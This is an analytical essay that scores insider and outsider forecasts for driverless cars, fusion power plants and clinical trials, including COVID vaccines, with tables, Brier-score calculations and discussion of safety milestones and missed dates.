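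Tesla had passed a million unsupervised miles by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That month it launched the Cybercab, a car built as a robotaxi, and eight crashes followed in two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). But four of them happened in driverless service at about five miles an hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

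Amazon's Zoox has given free rides in cars with no steering wheel in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025. On 30 July 2026, federal regulators cleared it to charge for rides once state and local authorities agree (Funk, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). The exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (Inland News Today, *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026). More than half a million people have ridden in Zoox's cars, but the insurance institute had no mileage figures for them, so it could not calculate a crash rate.

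### How early the insiders were

2024 is a reasonable date for when driverless cars became "safer than people in a mapped city". By the end of that year Waymo was carrying passengers in four cities, and the independent study covers driving up to then. Brin's five-year forecast ran to 2017. The public got driverless rides three years later, and good evidence that the rides were safer than human driving about seven years later. Krafcik made his forecast when the cars already existed, and it was nearly three years early for the rides and about six years early for the evidence.

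Part of the longer delay is the time it takes to measure safety, since the cars may have been safer than human drivers before they had driven far enough to show it. The best estimate is therefore that insiders predicted this milestone three to seven years too early.

Nobody can yet say how late the forecasts for driverless cars that work anywhere will be, because cars that can drive themselves in all conditions "do not yet exist", according to IIHS. Musk predicted in 2015 that they were two years away. Eleven years have passed, so that forecast is nine years late. His 2017 forecast is seven years late, and both delays are still growing. Most of the precise evidence on this milestone comes from Musk, who is unusually optimistic, although Brooks's list includes similar promises from carmakers.

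Urmson's 2019 forecast shows why insiders shouldn't all be treated alike. After a decade working on the problem, he expected robot cars to be everywhere between 2049 and 2069. The later date is only six years before that of Shladover, one of the field's best-known sceptics.

### The sceptics' dates

Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He is an outsider to driverless cars but not to robots. Hiltzik notes in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and formerly directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratories. He had no driverless car to sell, but he wanted to temper expectations he thought were irrational, which could have led him to predict later dates.

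He gave most of his forecasts as "no earlier than" a certain year. Five of them concern driverless taxis:

| Milestone | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A service in a major US city with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and San Francisco in 2022 |
| Services over a wider area in ten major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Not reached; in 2025 Brooks thought it unlikely before 2050 |
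| A service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looked like this by 2024 |
| The first kind of service in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Far off; in January Waymo planned to reach ten by the end of the year |
| A service on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

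The 2032 forecast is the important one. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) repeats his note that Waymo has a service that "looks and feels like" what he forecast, eight years earlier than he predicted. He doesn't count it, mainly because remote staff help when the cars can't handle a situation. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

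Some readers think he judges his own predictions too generously. In a Hacker News discussion of *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, which calvinfo posted, one accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering". The critic noted that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles between disengagements, in which the car hands control back to a human. Another reader replied that remote help doesn't count as a disengagement and that companies keep secret how often their cars need it. Cruise's cars had needed help about every five miles in 2023, and the critic conceded that a car which asked for help every five or ten minutes wouldn't count as self-driving.

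Brooks has a better case than the accusation suggests. His January 2019 comment, made more than three years before Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco, already ruled out a human operating the car remotely. But operating a car is different from supplying information it requests, and the 2032 forecast mentions neither. Waymo says that its remote staff supply information and that an outside audit found the arrangement consistent with calling the cars autonomous.

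The argument about remote staff hardly matters for a safety milestone, because passengers and pedestrians care whether the car hits anyone, and crash rates already include any good or harm the staff do. Judged on safety in a mapped city, Brooks's forecast was about eight years too late, a bigger miss than Brin's or Krafcik's. The miss is worse than eight years suggests, because he gave 2032 as the earliest possible year.

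Brooks's other dates have done better, but a "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the date. He forecast that freeways would have lanes reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021, which would be correct if the lanes came in 2022, in 2060 or never. He admits that the forecast was only technically correct, because he had expected the lanes to come and nobody built them.

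Shladover made a similar mistake. In 2016 he expected the next decade to bring automatic parking valets, slow campus shuttles, truck convoys and freeway lanes reserved for automated driving, according to *Scientific American Article*, a motoring forum post that summarizes his article. He was right that limited systems would come within ten years, but a forecaster who knows which problem is easiest may still not know which one people will work on. The companies skipped the easier projects and put their money into taxis on ordinary city streets, which were harder technically but had a bigger market.

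Other sceptics also expected driverless cars in cities later than they arrived. After months of interviews with people in the industry, a journalist concluded in The Drive's *The way we talk about autonomy is a lie and that's dangerous* that napping while a car drove you to your destination was "likely decades away". Waymo passengers can now do that, within limits. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was "years away" from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel. The Cybercab service opened eight months later.

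Outsiders were not always pessimistic. *What happened to self driving cars* (2021) was written by a computer scientist who had expected them to be commonplace by 2020. Some sceptics were right. Stanford Magazine's *In Two Years, There Could Be 10 Million Self-Driving Cars* (2018) reported a bet by Stephen Zoepf, who ran Stanford's automotive research centre. He bet a friend $500 for charity that no commercial driverless car would be able to take him from a hotel on the Las Vegas Strip to downtown by 27 May 2024. Zoox didn't offer the public rides in the city, even free ones, until 2025. The bet named a route, a date and a test, so it left no room for the kind of argument people have about Brooks's list.

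Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), researchers at MIT, forecast that fully automated driving would stay within limited regions and climates for at least ten years. Six years later, the forecast still holds. They made it after Waymo had opened in Phoenix, so they had seen what the technology could do and how slowly it was spreading.

### Why a good demonstration says little about the date

Engineers saw cars drive well many years before the cars were safe, which made it easy to assume that little work remained. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles would complete 98% of 20-mile demonstrations without a mistake. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. If each dangerous mistake injured someone, the car would have to become 265 times safer to match them, yet its demonstrations would look almost the same before and after that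 improvement.

The remaining mistakes also get harder to find. Here is an invented example of how that could work. The car fails in three groups of situations:

| Group | Kinds of situation | How often the car meets each kind | Failures from the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | Every 10,000 miles | One per 1,000 miles |
| Uncommon | 100 | Every million miles | One per 10,000 miles |
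| Rare | 1,000 | Every 100 million miles | One per 100,000 miles |

Fixing the common group removes 90% of the failures, and a small test fleet can find all ten kinds quickly, but the car still fails about every 9,000 miles. Fixing the uncommon group means finding situations that are each a hundred times rarer. Fixing both groups removes 99% of the original failures, but the car is still more than twice as dangerous as a human driver. Each remaining situation comes up once in 100 million miles, so Waymo's whole fleet would have met each one two or three times by June 2026.

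In 2018 Zoepf thought the industry was "80 to 90 percent on our way". He may well have been right, even though most of the driving needed to find rare situations was still to come. Simulation can shorten that search because engineers can create rare situations instead of waiting to meet them, but they can only create the ones they think of.

Some of the problems are individually ordinary, such as the traffic police and emergency vehicles on Shladover's list of troublesome encounters in Scientific American. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing the traffic. Six days later California barred the company from freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo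 had stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents and resumed them in July after making changes. Nobody was hurt, and the ban doesn't contradict the crash figures for city streets, but it does show how poorly a record on one kind of road predicts safety on another.

Other failures appear only when many cars meet the same problem at once, so testing one car would not reveal them. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They are designed to treat these as four-way stops, but some asked remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages.

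Deaths are harder still to rule out, because they are so rare. To show that its cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do, a company needs about 275 million miles without a death, as Kalra and Paddock calculated. A death during the test doesn't prove that the cars are worse than people, but it makes the test longer:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the cars are no worse than people |
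|---|---|
| 0 | About 275 million |
| 1 | About 435 million |
| 2 | About 575 million |

Waymo was about four million miles short of the first figure in June 2026. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco had hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the death rate for human drivers includes crashes involving blameless drivers, so this crash has to count. If it were the only death, the target would be 435 million miles. Waymo's fleet averaged nearly three million miles a week between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and at that pace it would reach that target in the second half of 2027.

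Even that assumes that the car stayed the same over all those miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from older miles may not apply to the current cars. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few to compare. Reimer also thinks that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers to expand. Showing that their death rate is a tenth of the human one would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death, or more than 18 years at Waymo's recent pace.

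## Fusion: forecasts of a working power plant

Fusion forecasts mostly predict when a machine will produce useful electricity, and hardly ever when a hazard will fall below a stated level. They are therefore good evidence of how well people predict when hard technical problems in general will be solved, but only partly relevant to safety. The record is much longer than the one for driverless cars, because researchers have been promising reactors since at least the 1960s.

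Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms into heavier ones, as the sun does. The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, in a plasma (a gas of charged particles) at about 100 million degrees. Most big experiments are tokamaks, which hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field.

"Working" can mean several things here too. At scientific breakeven, the reaction releases as much energy as it takes to heat the plasma. Physicists call the ratio of the two Q, so breakeven is Q = 1. Net electricity, where the plant generates more power than it uses, is much harder. The physicist John Holdren illustrates the gap in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) with the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England. In 2023 it produced 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds, a third of the heating power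 that went into the plasma. But the whole system drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, roughly 70 times the 7 or so megawatts that the fusion power could have generated.

### Forty years of "years away"

An old joke says fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested this against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They recorded each publication's estimate of how many years away fusion was, fitted a curve to the estimates for a first demonstration plant, and used it to find the expected wait at ten-year intervals. Adding each wait to the year it was estimated for gives an implied arrival date.

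| Year | Expected wait | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The first forecast date has passed without a working plant. In the twenty years after 1992, the implied date moved back by more than 28 years, so the expected wait grew. The date then stopped moving, which may mean researchers now understand how much work is left, but nobody can check this before about 2040.

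Takeda and colleagues treat any shortening of the predicted wait as progress. But the predicted date stays the same only if the wait shortens by ten years every decade. In the straight line they fitted to the demonstration-plant figures, the wait shortens by only 2.5 years a decade, so the date slips by 7.5 years. In the line for commercial plants, it shortens by 4.3 years a decade. (These slopes come from the paper's table of results. One sentence in the text swaps them.) Neither line is statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce slopes this steep about one time in five or six. The curves fit better and are significant.

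The data behind the curves are weak. About a dozen of the 45 publications just repeat the joke. One entry reads "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy", and another, counted as a forecast of 50 years, is a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Takeda's 2018 chapter, which quotes the joke, counts as a forecast of 30. Nearly all of these are in the commercial group, so they barely affect the four waits in the table. But the demonstration group has only one entry from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", and the only expired date in the table is based on that remark.

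Takeda is also an insider. He co-founded the start-up Kyoto Fusioneering and is its chief strategist, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*. That is a reason to check the paper, which anyone can do because it includes the quotations.

Turchi (2022), another insider, remembers a worse record. In *Fusion power's future*, he looks back on 60 years of briefings and says that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on, so the promised date slipped two years for every year that passed. This is one man's recollection, and he adds that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

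### The committees' dates and the companies' dates

Original reports are better evidence than collected remarks. Holdren chaired a committee on fusion's safety and economics whose members came mainly from national laboratories, universities and industry. In *Summary of the Report of the Senior Committee*, Holdren, Berwald and colleagues (1987) forecast large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest and "more probably 2030 and beyond". Takeda and colleagues took the same forecast from the committee's full report of 1989 and recorded it as 25 to 40 years away. The middle of that range is about 2021, which the committee thought was probably too early.

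The committee expected magnetic machines to break even within a few years and a demonstration reactor to follow twenty years after that, "say, by 2010". Three years later, the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990) set goals of a demonstration plant by 2025, 15 years later than the previous official date, and a commercial plant by 2040.

The two best-known companies have promised to go faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC. It then plans to build a power plant, ARC, to supply the grid in the early 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Helion, based near Seattle, uses short pulses of fusion and aims to convert the plasma's energy directly into electricity. Its prototype is called Polaris, and its first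 power plant is called Orion.

| Made | Who | Milestone and date | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Holdren's committee | Breakeven in a magnetic machine, "in the next few years" | Forecast | Not reached |
| 1987 | Holdren's committee | Demonstration reactor, about 2010 | Forecast, if funding held up | None exists |
| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee | Ignition with lasers, before 2000 | Goal, if funded | Reached in December 2022 |
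| 1990 | Fusion Policy Advisory Committee | Demonstration plant, by 2025 | Goal, if funded | None exists |
| By 2022 | Helion | Net electricity from Polaris, 2024 | Forecast | Missed |
| By 2022 | Commonwealth | SPARC complete, 2025 | Goal | Completion due in 2027 |
| 2025 | Helion | Electricity for Microsoft, 2028 | Goal | Open, but full power will come later |
| 2026 | Commonwealth | ARC supplying the grid, early 2030s | Goal | Open |

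All six forecast dates that have passed were too early. Only one of the six milestones has since been reached, at least 22 years late, at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California.

Helion also changed the wording of its targets. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company now describes Polaris's aim as demonstrating "electricity from fusion" rather than net electricity. A machine could do that while using far more power than it made. Helion says the industry had never defined "net electricity" well. The company used to predict on its website that Orion would be producing electricity by 2028, but now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining them. An executive told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. A scorer who used the new wording could record a success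 in 2028 even if Helion achieved much less than it had originally promised.

Helion (2026) announced in February that Polaris had reached 150 million degrees and produced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, both firsts for a private company. Neither result was the milestone for which Helion had given a date.

Commonwealth's delay is smaller, at about two years. It began building SPARC in 2021 and planned to finish in 2025. By the summer of 2026 the machine was about 80% complete, and the chief executive expected to finish in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base. In Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, the company's chief science officer recalls that outside experts who looked at the design doubted only whether anyone could build the magnets. The company settled that doubt in 2021, when a large prototype worked, and it has since tested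 13 production magnets that behave almost identically. SPARC is designed for Q above 10, so it could fall well short and still break even.

If SPARC breaks even in 2027, the 1987 committee's twenty-year interval would put a demonstration plant at about 2047, while Commonwealth expects to supply the grid roughly five years after breakeven. The main disagreement is therefore over how hard the work is after breakeven. Holdren thinks the remaining problems are "not much easier than the breakeven problem itself". Fast neutrons weaken the reactor's structure and make it radioactive, and a plant has to breed its own tritium because almost none occurs naturally. He would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He has specialist knowledge and no obvious stake, since he gave up his fusion consulting posts in 1994, but he admits that he hasn't followed the field closely since 2017.

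Other physicists doubt Helion's design more than its schedule. Timothée Nicolas, who placed himself at the pessimistic end of the field, argued in a 2026 paper that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude". Karl Lackner questioned whether the fuel's atomic nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's plan requires. The company replies that it can recover energy before the fuel cools, and more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

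### Are there outsiders to score?

Few outsider forecasts of fusion can be scored. Takeda polled 4,000 members of the Japanese public, and the most common answer, given by 27%, was that fusion would first generate electricity within ten years. That is more optimistic than what most of the scientists in his review expected, and it can't be marked wrong until about 2036. In a 1979 audit, the American government's GAO estimated that fusion would take at least about two decades from the start of commercialisation to contribute significantly to energy supply, but commercialisation had no start date.

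The closest thing to a scoreable forecast comes from a plasma physicist's anonymous review of a book about fusion, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022). The reviewer had nearly worked for one of the fusion companies but worked for none of them, and is more a domain expert than an outsider. The reviewer defined "getting fusion" as reaching Q above 5, either continuously or in pulses at least once a second, or selling fusion power, and gave SPARC a 30% chance of this by 2025 and Helion 5%. Neither succeeded, so the Brier score is 0.046. That is good, but two forecasts prove very little, and forecasting 0% for both would have earned a perfect score of zero. The review does show that a specialist discounted the companies' dates in advance. The reviewer's boldest forecasts, including an 80% chance that somebody gets fusion before 2035, have yet to resolve.

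### Where safety comes in

ITER, a huge tokamak that Europe, the United States, China, Russia and others are building in southern France, has had trouble with its schedule and its regulator. As of 2022, it was due to start experiments in 2025 and reach full capacity in 2035. In 2024 its managers delayed the start of research by nine years, to 2034, and moved deuterium-tritium operation to 2039.

The French nuclear regulator held up assembly early in 2022 because it wanted more evidence about radiation shielding and other matters. The anonymous physicist put that delay at six months and dismissed it as normal for regulators. The delay accounts for little of the nine years, but it shows that a safety question can postpone a performance milestone, a possibility that a forecaster who thinks only about plasma physics will miss.

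The physicist worried most about disruptions, in which the plasma becomes unstable and hits the wall all at once. One bad disruption could melt equipment that takes years to repair, and disruptions become more likely as operators push for higher Q. The danger is mainly to the machine, but it resembles the rare failures of driverless cars, because reaching breakeven for a few seconds wouldn't show that a tokamak can run for a year undamaged. "A year at full power without a damaging disruption, by 2040" would be a proper safety milestone, but the companies' headline dates are for other milestones. Stellarators, which twist the magnetic field with external coils, avoid disruptions but are harder to build.

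The main hazards to the public are leaking tritium and radioactive metal. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Washington State had given Helion's Orion plant licences for radioactive materials and radioactive air emissions. The company therefore has official permission to go ahead before anyone can measure how much the plant releases in operation.

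### Does a lack of money excuse the missed dates?

Fusion researchers often reply that their dates were for a programme that was never funded. In the 1970s the US Department of Energy drew up plans to deliver fusion in 15 to 30 years, depending on the budget. It also described a level of spending that would keep existing laboratories open but never produce a reactor. Actual American spending was below that level, according to the anonymous physicist. Paz-Soldan, in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, adds that budgets rose with the 1970s oil crisis and collapsed after oil prices fell in the late 1980s, and that the programme then stagnated for twenty years. He directs Columbia University's fusion centre, so he has an interest in this explanation, but the old reports do include funding conditions. Holdren and colleagues assumed that the United States, Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union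 would together keep spending about $1.5 billion a year in 1985 dollars. The 1990 committee warned that without new money the programme would have no "reasonably-timed energy objectives".

Extrapolating from past progress would have failed for the same reason. Physicists measure progress by multiplying the plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. Until about 2000 this figure doubled every 1.8 years, and the trend pointed to a commercial reactor in 2005. Progress stalled because the next step needed a machine that no country was willing to pay for alone.

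A forecast of the form "by 2025, if funded" doesn't cover what happens without the funding. If the money never comes, a scorer should set the forecast aside, so insiders get neither credit nor blame. But readers usually want to know what will happen, so somebody has to forecast the budget too. Suppose a committee thinks a plant has a 70% chance of being finished on time with full funding and a 5% chance without it, and that full funding has a 20% chance. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%. If a headline gives only the date, readers can't tell that the plant will probably be late, and a committee asking for money has a reason to leave out the 18%.

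Poor funding excuses much of the delay in the demonstration plants promised for 2010 and 2025. It is a weaker excuse for the 1987 forecast of breakeven, because the machines that were supposed to achieve it were already running or nearly built. No magnetic machine has reached breakeven in the 39 years since. Funding is an even weaker excuse for the companies. Commonwealth had raised about $2 billion by 2022 and has now raised $4 billion, and Helion has raised $1.5 billion, yet both missed their first big dates. Their delays so far are about two years, far shorter than the committees', but the companies had set those dates only a few years ahead.

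## Drug development: trial results, deadlines and side effects

People who run clinical trials have much less room than fusion companies to reword a milestone as its date approaches. Before a trial starts, its organisers enter it in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, stating what they will measure, how many patients they want and when they expect to finish. The trial is positive if the treatment beats the comparison on the primary outcome, the measurement that matters most, by more than chance would easily explain. Scorers can check the first version of the registry entry to see what the trial was supposed to show and when.

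A regulator decides whether a drug can go on sale and which warnings its label must carry, so the company can't decide on its own that the drug works. These rules make forecasts much easier to check, though they don't make anyone a better forecaster.

### Investigators' forecasts for their own trials

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead investigators how they expected their new trials to go. Every month between September 2013 and April 2017, they searched a trial registry for trials that had not started recruiting. They emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 trials, and 740 replied. Each investigator gave the percentage chance that the trial would have a positive result, that it would recruit its target number of patients, and that it would finish by the date in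 its first registry entry.

Unlike the fusion companies' headline dates, the survey separates goals from forecasts. The registry date is a goal, and the investigator's percentage is a forecast of how likely the trial is to meet it.

The investigators are insiders, since their careers and reputations depend partly on their trials. But about three-quarters of the trials had only non-commercial sponsors, and some tested supplements, devices or behavioural treatments instead of drugs.

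By June 2019 the researchers could check 104 forecasts about positive results, 281 about recruitment and 536 about finishing on time. They compared the investigators' forecasts with a baseline that gave every trial the same probability, based on how often other trials had succeeded.

| Event | Investigators' average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Base-rate forecast | Its Brier score |
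|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 48.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 54.0% | 0.26 |
| Finished on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 27.3% | 0.14 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events, and most of all about deadlines, as we would expect from the planning fallacy. On recruitment, 56% of them put the chance of success at 90% or higher, but only 43% of the trials succeeded. The scoring was strict, since a trial that closed a day late or recruited 99 of its 100 patients counted as a failure, but the survey had asked about exactly those thresholds.

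Some forecasts of a positive result were too high given the limited statistical power of trials. Researchers often design a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a positive result if the treatment works as well as they assume. An investigator who is 75% sure of that assumption should forecast about 0.75 × 80% = 60%, ignoring the small chance that a weaker treatment produces a positive result by luck. Even an investigator who is certain of the assumption should forecast only 80%, but 22% of the investigators forecast 90% or more.

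### How a constant forecast beat them on deadlines

The base rate for deadlines comes from 7,327 registered trials with a recorded completion date, of which 27.3% had finished on time. Suppose somebody had given 27.3% as the answer for all 536 trials in the survey. Each of the 72 trials that finished on time would have added (1 − 0.273)² = 0.529 to the total error, and each of the 464 late ones would have added 0.273² = 0.0745. The Brier score is the average:

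(72 × 0.529 + 464 × 0.0745) / 536 ≈ 0.14

The most common answer from investigators was 80%. If the trial then finished late, as most did, that answer scored 0.80² = 0.64.

We can also split the score of any constant forecast into two parts. If p is the forecast and f is how often the event happens, then:

Brier score = f(1 − f) + (p − f)²

Anyone who gives every trial the same answer gets the first part of the score, which is 0.116 here. The second part is the penalty for choosing the wrong number. For 27.3% the penalty is only 0.019, although that answer is twice the true rate. For 72.2%, the investigators' average, it is 0.345, which gives a total of 0.46. The investigators scored 0.52, so the differences between their forecasts made their score worse than if they had all given the group's average answer.

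The investigators could not have looked up the base rate when answering, because Benjamin and colleagues calculated it in December 2019 from trials registered in the same years as the ones in the survey. But the exact number hardly matters, since any constant forecast from 0% to 76% would have beaten the investigators by the same formula. Saying 0% every time would have scored 0.13, slightly better than the base rate.

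The base rate also probably overstated how often trials finished on time, because it left out trials with no recorded completion date, and many of those were presumably still running after their deadlines. The survey counted such trials as late.

### What the investigators did know

The investigators did better at distinguishing trials that would succeed from those that would fail. The researchers measured this with the AUC ("area under the curve"). The survey had 45 trials with a positive result and 59 without, which makes 45 × 59 = 2,655 pairs of one positive trial and one other. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the positive trial's investigator gave the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

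The investigators' AUC for positive results was about 0.76, meaning that if we pair a trial that had a positive result with one that didn't, they gave the positive trial the higher probability about three times in four. With only 104 trials, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85, but even the low end is better than guessing. Their Brier score of 0.25 does not reflect this skill because their forecasts were too high overall. Lowering every forecast by 16 percentage points would have improved the score to about 0.22.

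Each investigator made forecasts for a single trial, so the ranking comes only from comparing different investigators' answers. This means that one investigator's 80% and another's 40% were somewhat comparable. An ethics committee or funder reading many such forecasts could use them to decide which trials to question, while ignoring the exact percentages.

This skill didn't extend to predicting timing. The AUC was 0.64 for recruitment and 0.55 for finishing on time, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. Of the investigators who thought their trial would more likely than not finish on time, 14% were right, while 13% of all trials finished on time. The predictions of Buehler's thesis students had been a much better guide to which of them would take longest. The investigators' knowledge of their own plans may have helped so little because a trial has to wait for patients to enrol,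 whereas a student mostly controls when a thesis gets finished.

The survey had no group of human outsiders, so it can't show that outsiders would have done better. It does show that a simple rule did better on deadlines and recruitment. The AUC doesn't prove that investigators had an advantage over everyone else, because an outsider who knew each trial's phase, disease and treatment might have ranked the trials just as well.

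In an earlier study, Benjamin and colleagues compared trial investigators with independent experts. They report that neurologists were poor at forecasting how patients in three trials would respond, and they did not find investigators more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts. If that holds more widely, the optimism may come more from belonging to a field than from having a stake in a particular trial.

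Only 16.7% of the investigators replied, although they resembled a sample of non-responders on most of the measures the researchers checked. Results were available for 104 of the 740 trials. Positive trials tend to report sooner, so the full set may have had an even lower success rate. The investigators also had little reason to think hard, since nobody paid them for accuracy, and nearly all their answers were multiples of five. Some may have given a high number to sound confident.

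For a fourth question, on safety, investigators gave the chance that severe side effects would exceed 10% for a single treatment or 15% for a combination. The researchers did not report the results for this question. These were the only forecasts they couldn't score, because trials describe side effects too inconsistently, even though the field has public registries and fixed outcomes.

### Cancer researchers and experiments in mice

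Cancer drugs have usually looked promising in animals before they reach patients. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials after promising early results never get a licence from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017). The study tested whether researchers could predict which early results would be reproduced.

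Another project was repeating well-known cancer experiments, and the study used the first six that involved tumours in mice. It recruited 138 experts who had published on related subjects and 58 graduate students and postdoctoral trainees. For each experiment, they estimated the chance that the repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and the chance that the effect would be at least as large as the original. The experts' estimates averaged 75% and 50%. Five of the six repeats had reported results by the time of the study, and none succeeded by either measure.

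The experts' Brier score was 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for the size of the effect, both worse than saying 50% every time. But because all five repeats failed, the scores measure only how pessimistic people were. Someone would have scored 0.56 by always saying 75% and a perfect zero by always saying 0%. We can't tell from the study whether the experts could rank the experiments well, because there were no successes to rank above the failures.

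The study gives some evidence about how closeness to a subject affects forecasts. The researchers found each expert through papers related to one or more of the experiments, so they could compare experts' forecasts on their own topics with their forecasts on other topics. Experts gave a probability of 75% or more in 63% of forecasts on their own topic and 51% of the others. Their forecasts of significance were less accurate on their own topic, with a Brier score of 0.61 compared with 0.52 elsewhere, although chance could explain that difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were also less accurate.

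By contrast, researchers with a high h-index, a measure of how much they have published and how often others cite their work, gave lower forecasts and so scored better. On the three experiments that both groups forecast, the trainees did worse than the experts on significance, scoring 0.51 against the experts' 0.43. The typical trainee did better on the size of the effect.

Critics blamed the project that repeated the experiments. It had trouble getting the original materials, and its fixed protocols left little room to adjust when something went wrong. Two of the repeats were so hard to interpret that they may provide little evidence about the original findings. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the experts may have been right about the biology and wrong about how hard the experiments were to repeat. That is still a forecasting mistake, because the experts were asked to predict what the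 repeat experiments would show. Similarly, an engineer can be right that a design is sound but wrong about when anyone will get it to work.

### Vaccine dates in the summer of 2020

Forecasts for COVID-19 vaccines erred in the other direction. Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, compared 28 vaccine experts with about 2,000 members of the public in the United States and Canada. They ran the surveys in June and July 2020, when three vaccines had reached the last stage of testing before approval. Both groups estimated when a large trial would report results, when people at high risk could get a vaccine, and when the general public could.

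The typical expert expected vaccines to be available to the general public in September or October 2021, the typical American in August, and the typical Canadian in September. Vaccines became available in late spring, so the experts' forecasts were about four or five months too late and the Americans' about three. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups' forecasts for the two earlier milestones were also too late, but the experts' were closer by one to two and a half months.

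The public's typical answer was close to the experts' partly because errors in both directions cancelled out. For the date of general availability, 38% of the public gave an answer earlier than the typical expert thought possible, and 17% gave one later than the latest date the typical expert thought possible.

Other researchers had been cautious too. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* (Cabral, Braga and Mota, 2021) surveyed virus researchers in May 2020. Of the 1,219 who answered a question about timing, 63% thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months and 24% thought it would take longer. Several countries started vaccinating seven months after the survey. News reports at the time of Kane's survey put general availability in early 2021, which was closer than the experts' dates.

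These surveys are better evidence about domain experts than about insiders. Only 4% of Cabral's respondents worked in industry. Kane's experts came from universities, industry and public health, and the comparison with the public doesn't separate them by employer. The comparison is still a reason not to assume that people who know a technology well will always expect it too soon, because these experts, like the wind-power specialists, expected progress across a field to be slower than it was.

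### Who was closer about vaccine safety?

Kane's survey also asked about two possible setbacks. One was that the first large trial in the United States or Canada would fail to show that the vaccine worked. The typical expert gave this a 40% chance and the typical member of the public 55%. The first large trials succeeded, so the experts were closer.

The second was that the first vaccine widely used in either country would receive a boxed warning from the FDA. This is the agency's strongest warning, which it usually reserves for side effects that could cause death or serious injury. The typical expert put the probability at 30% and the typical member of the public put it at 59%. People who thought the hurry would cause more errors in the research gave higher probabilities.

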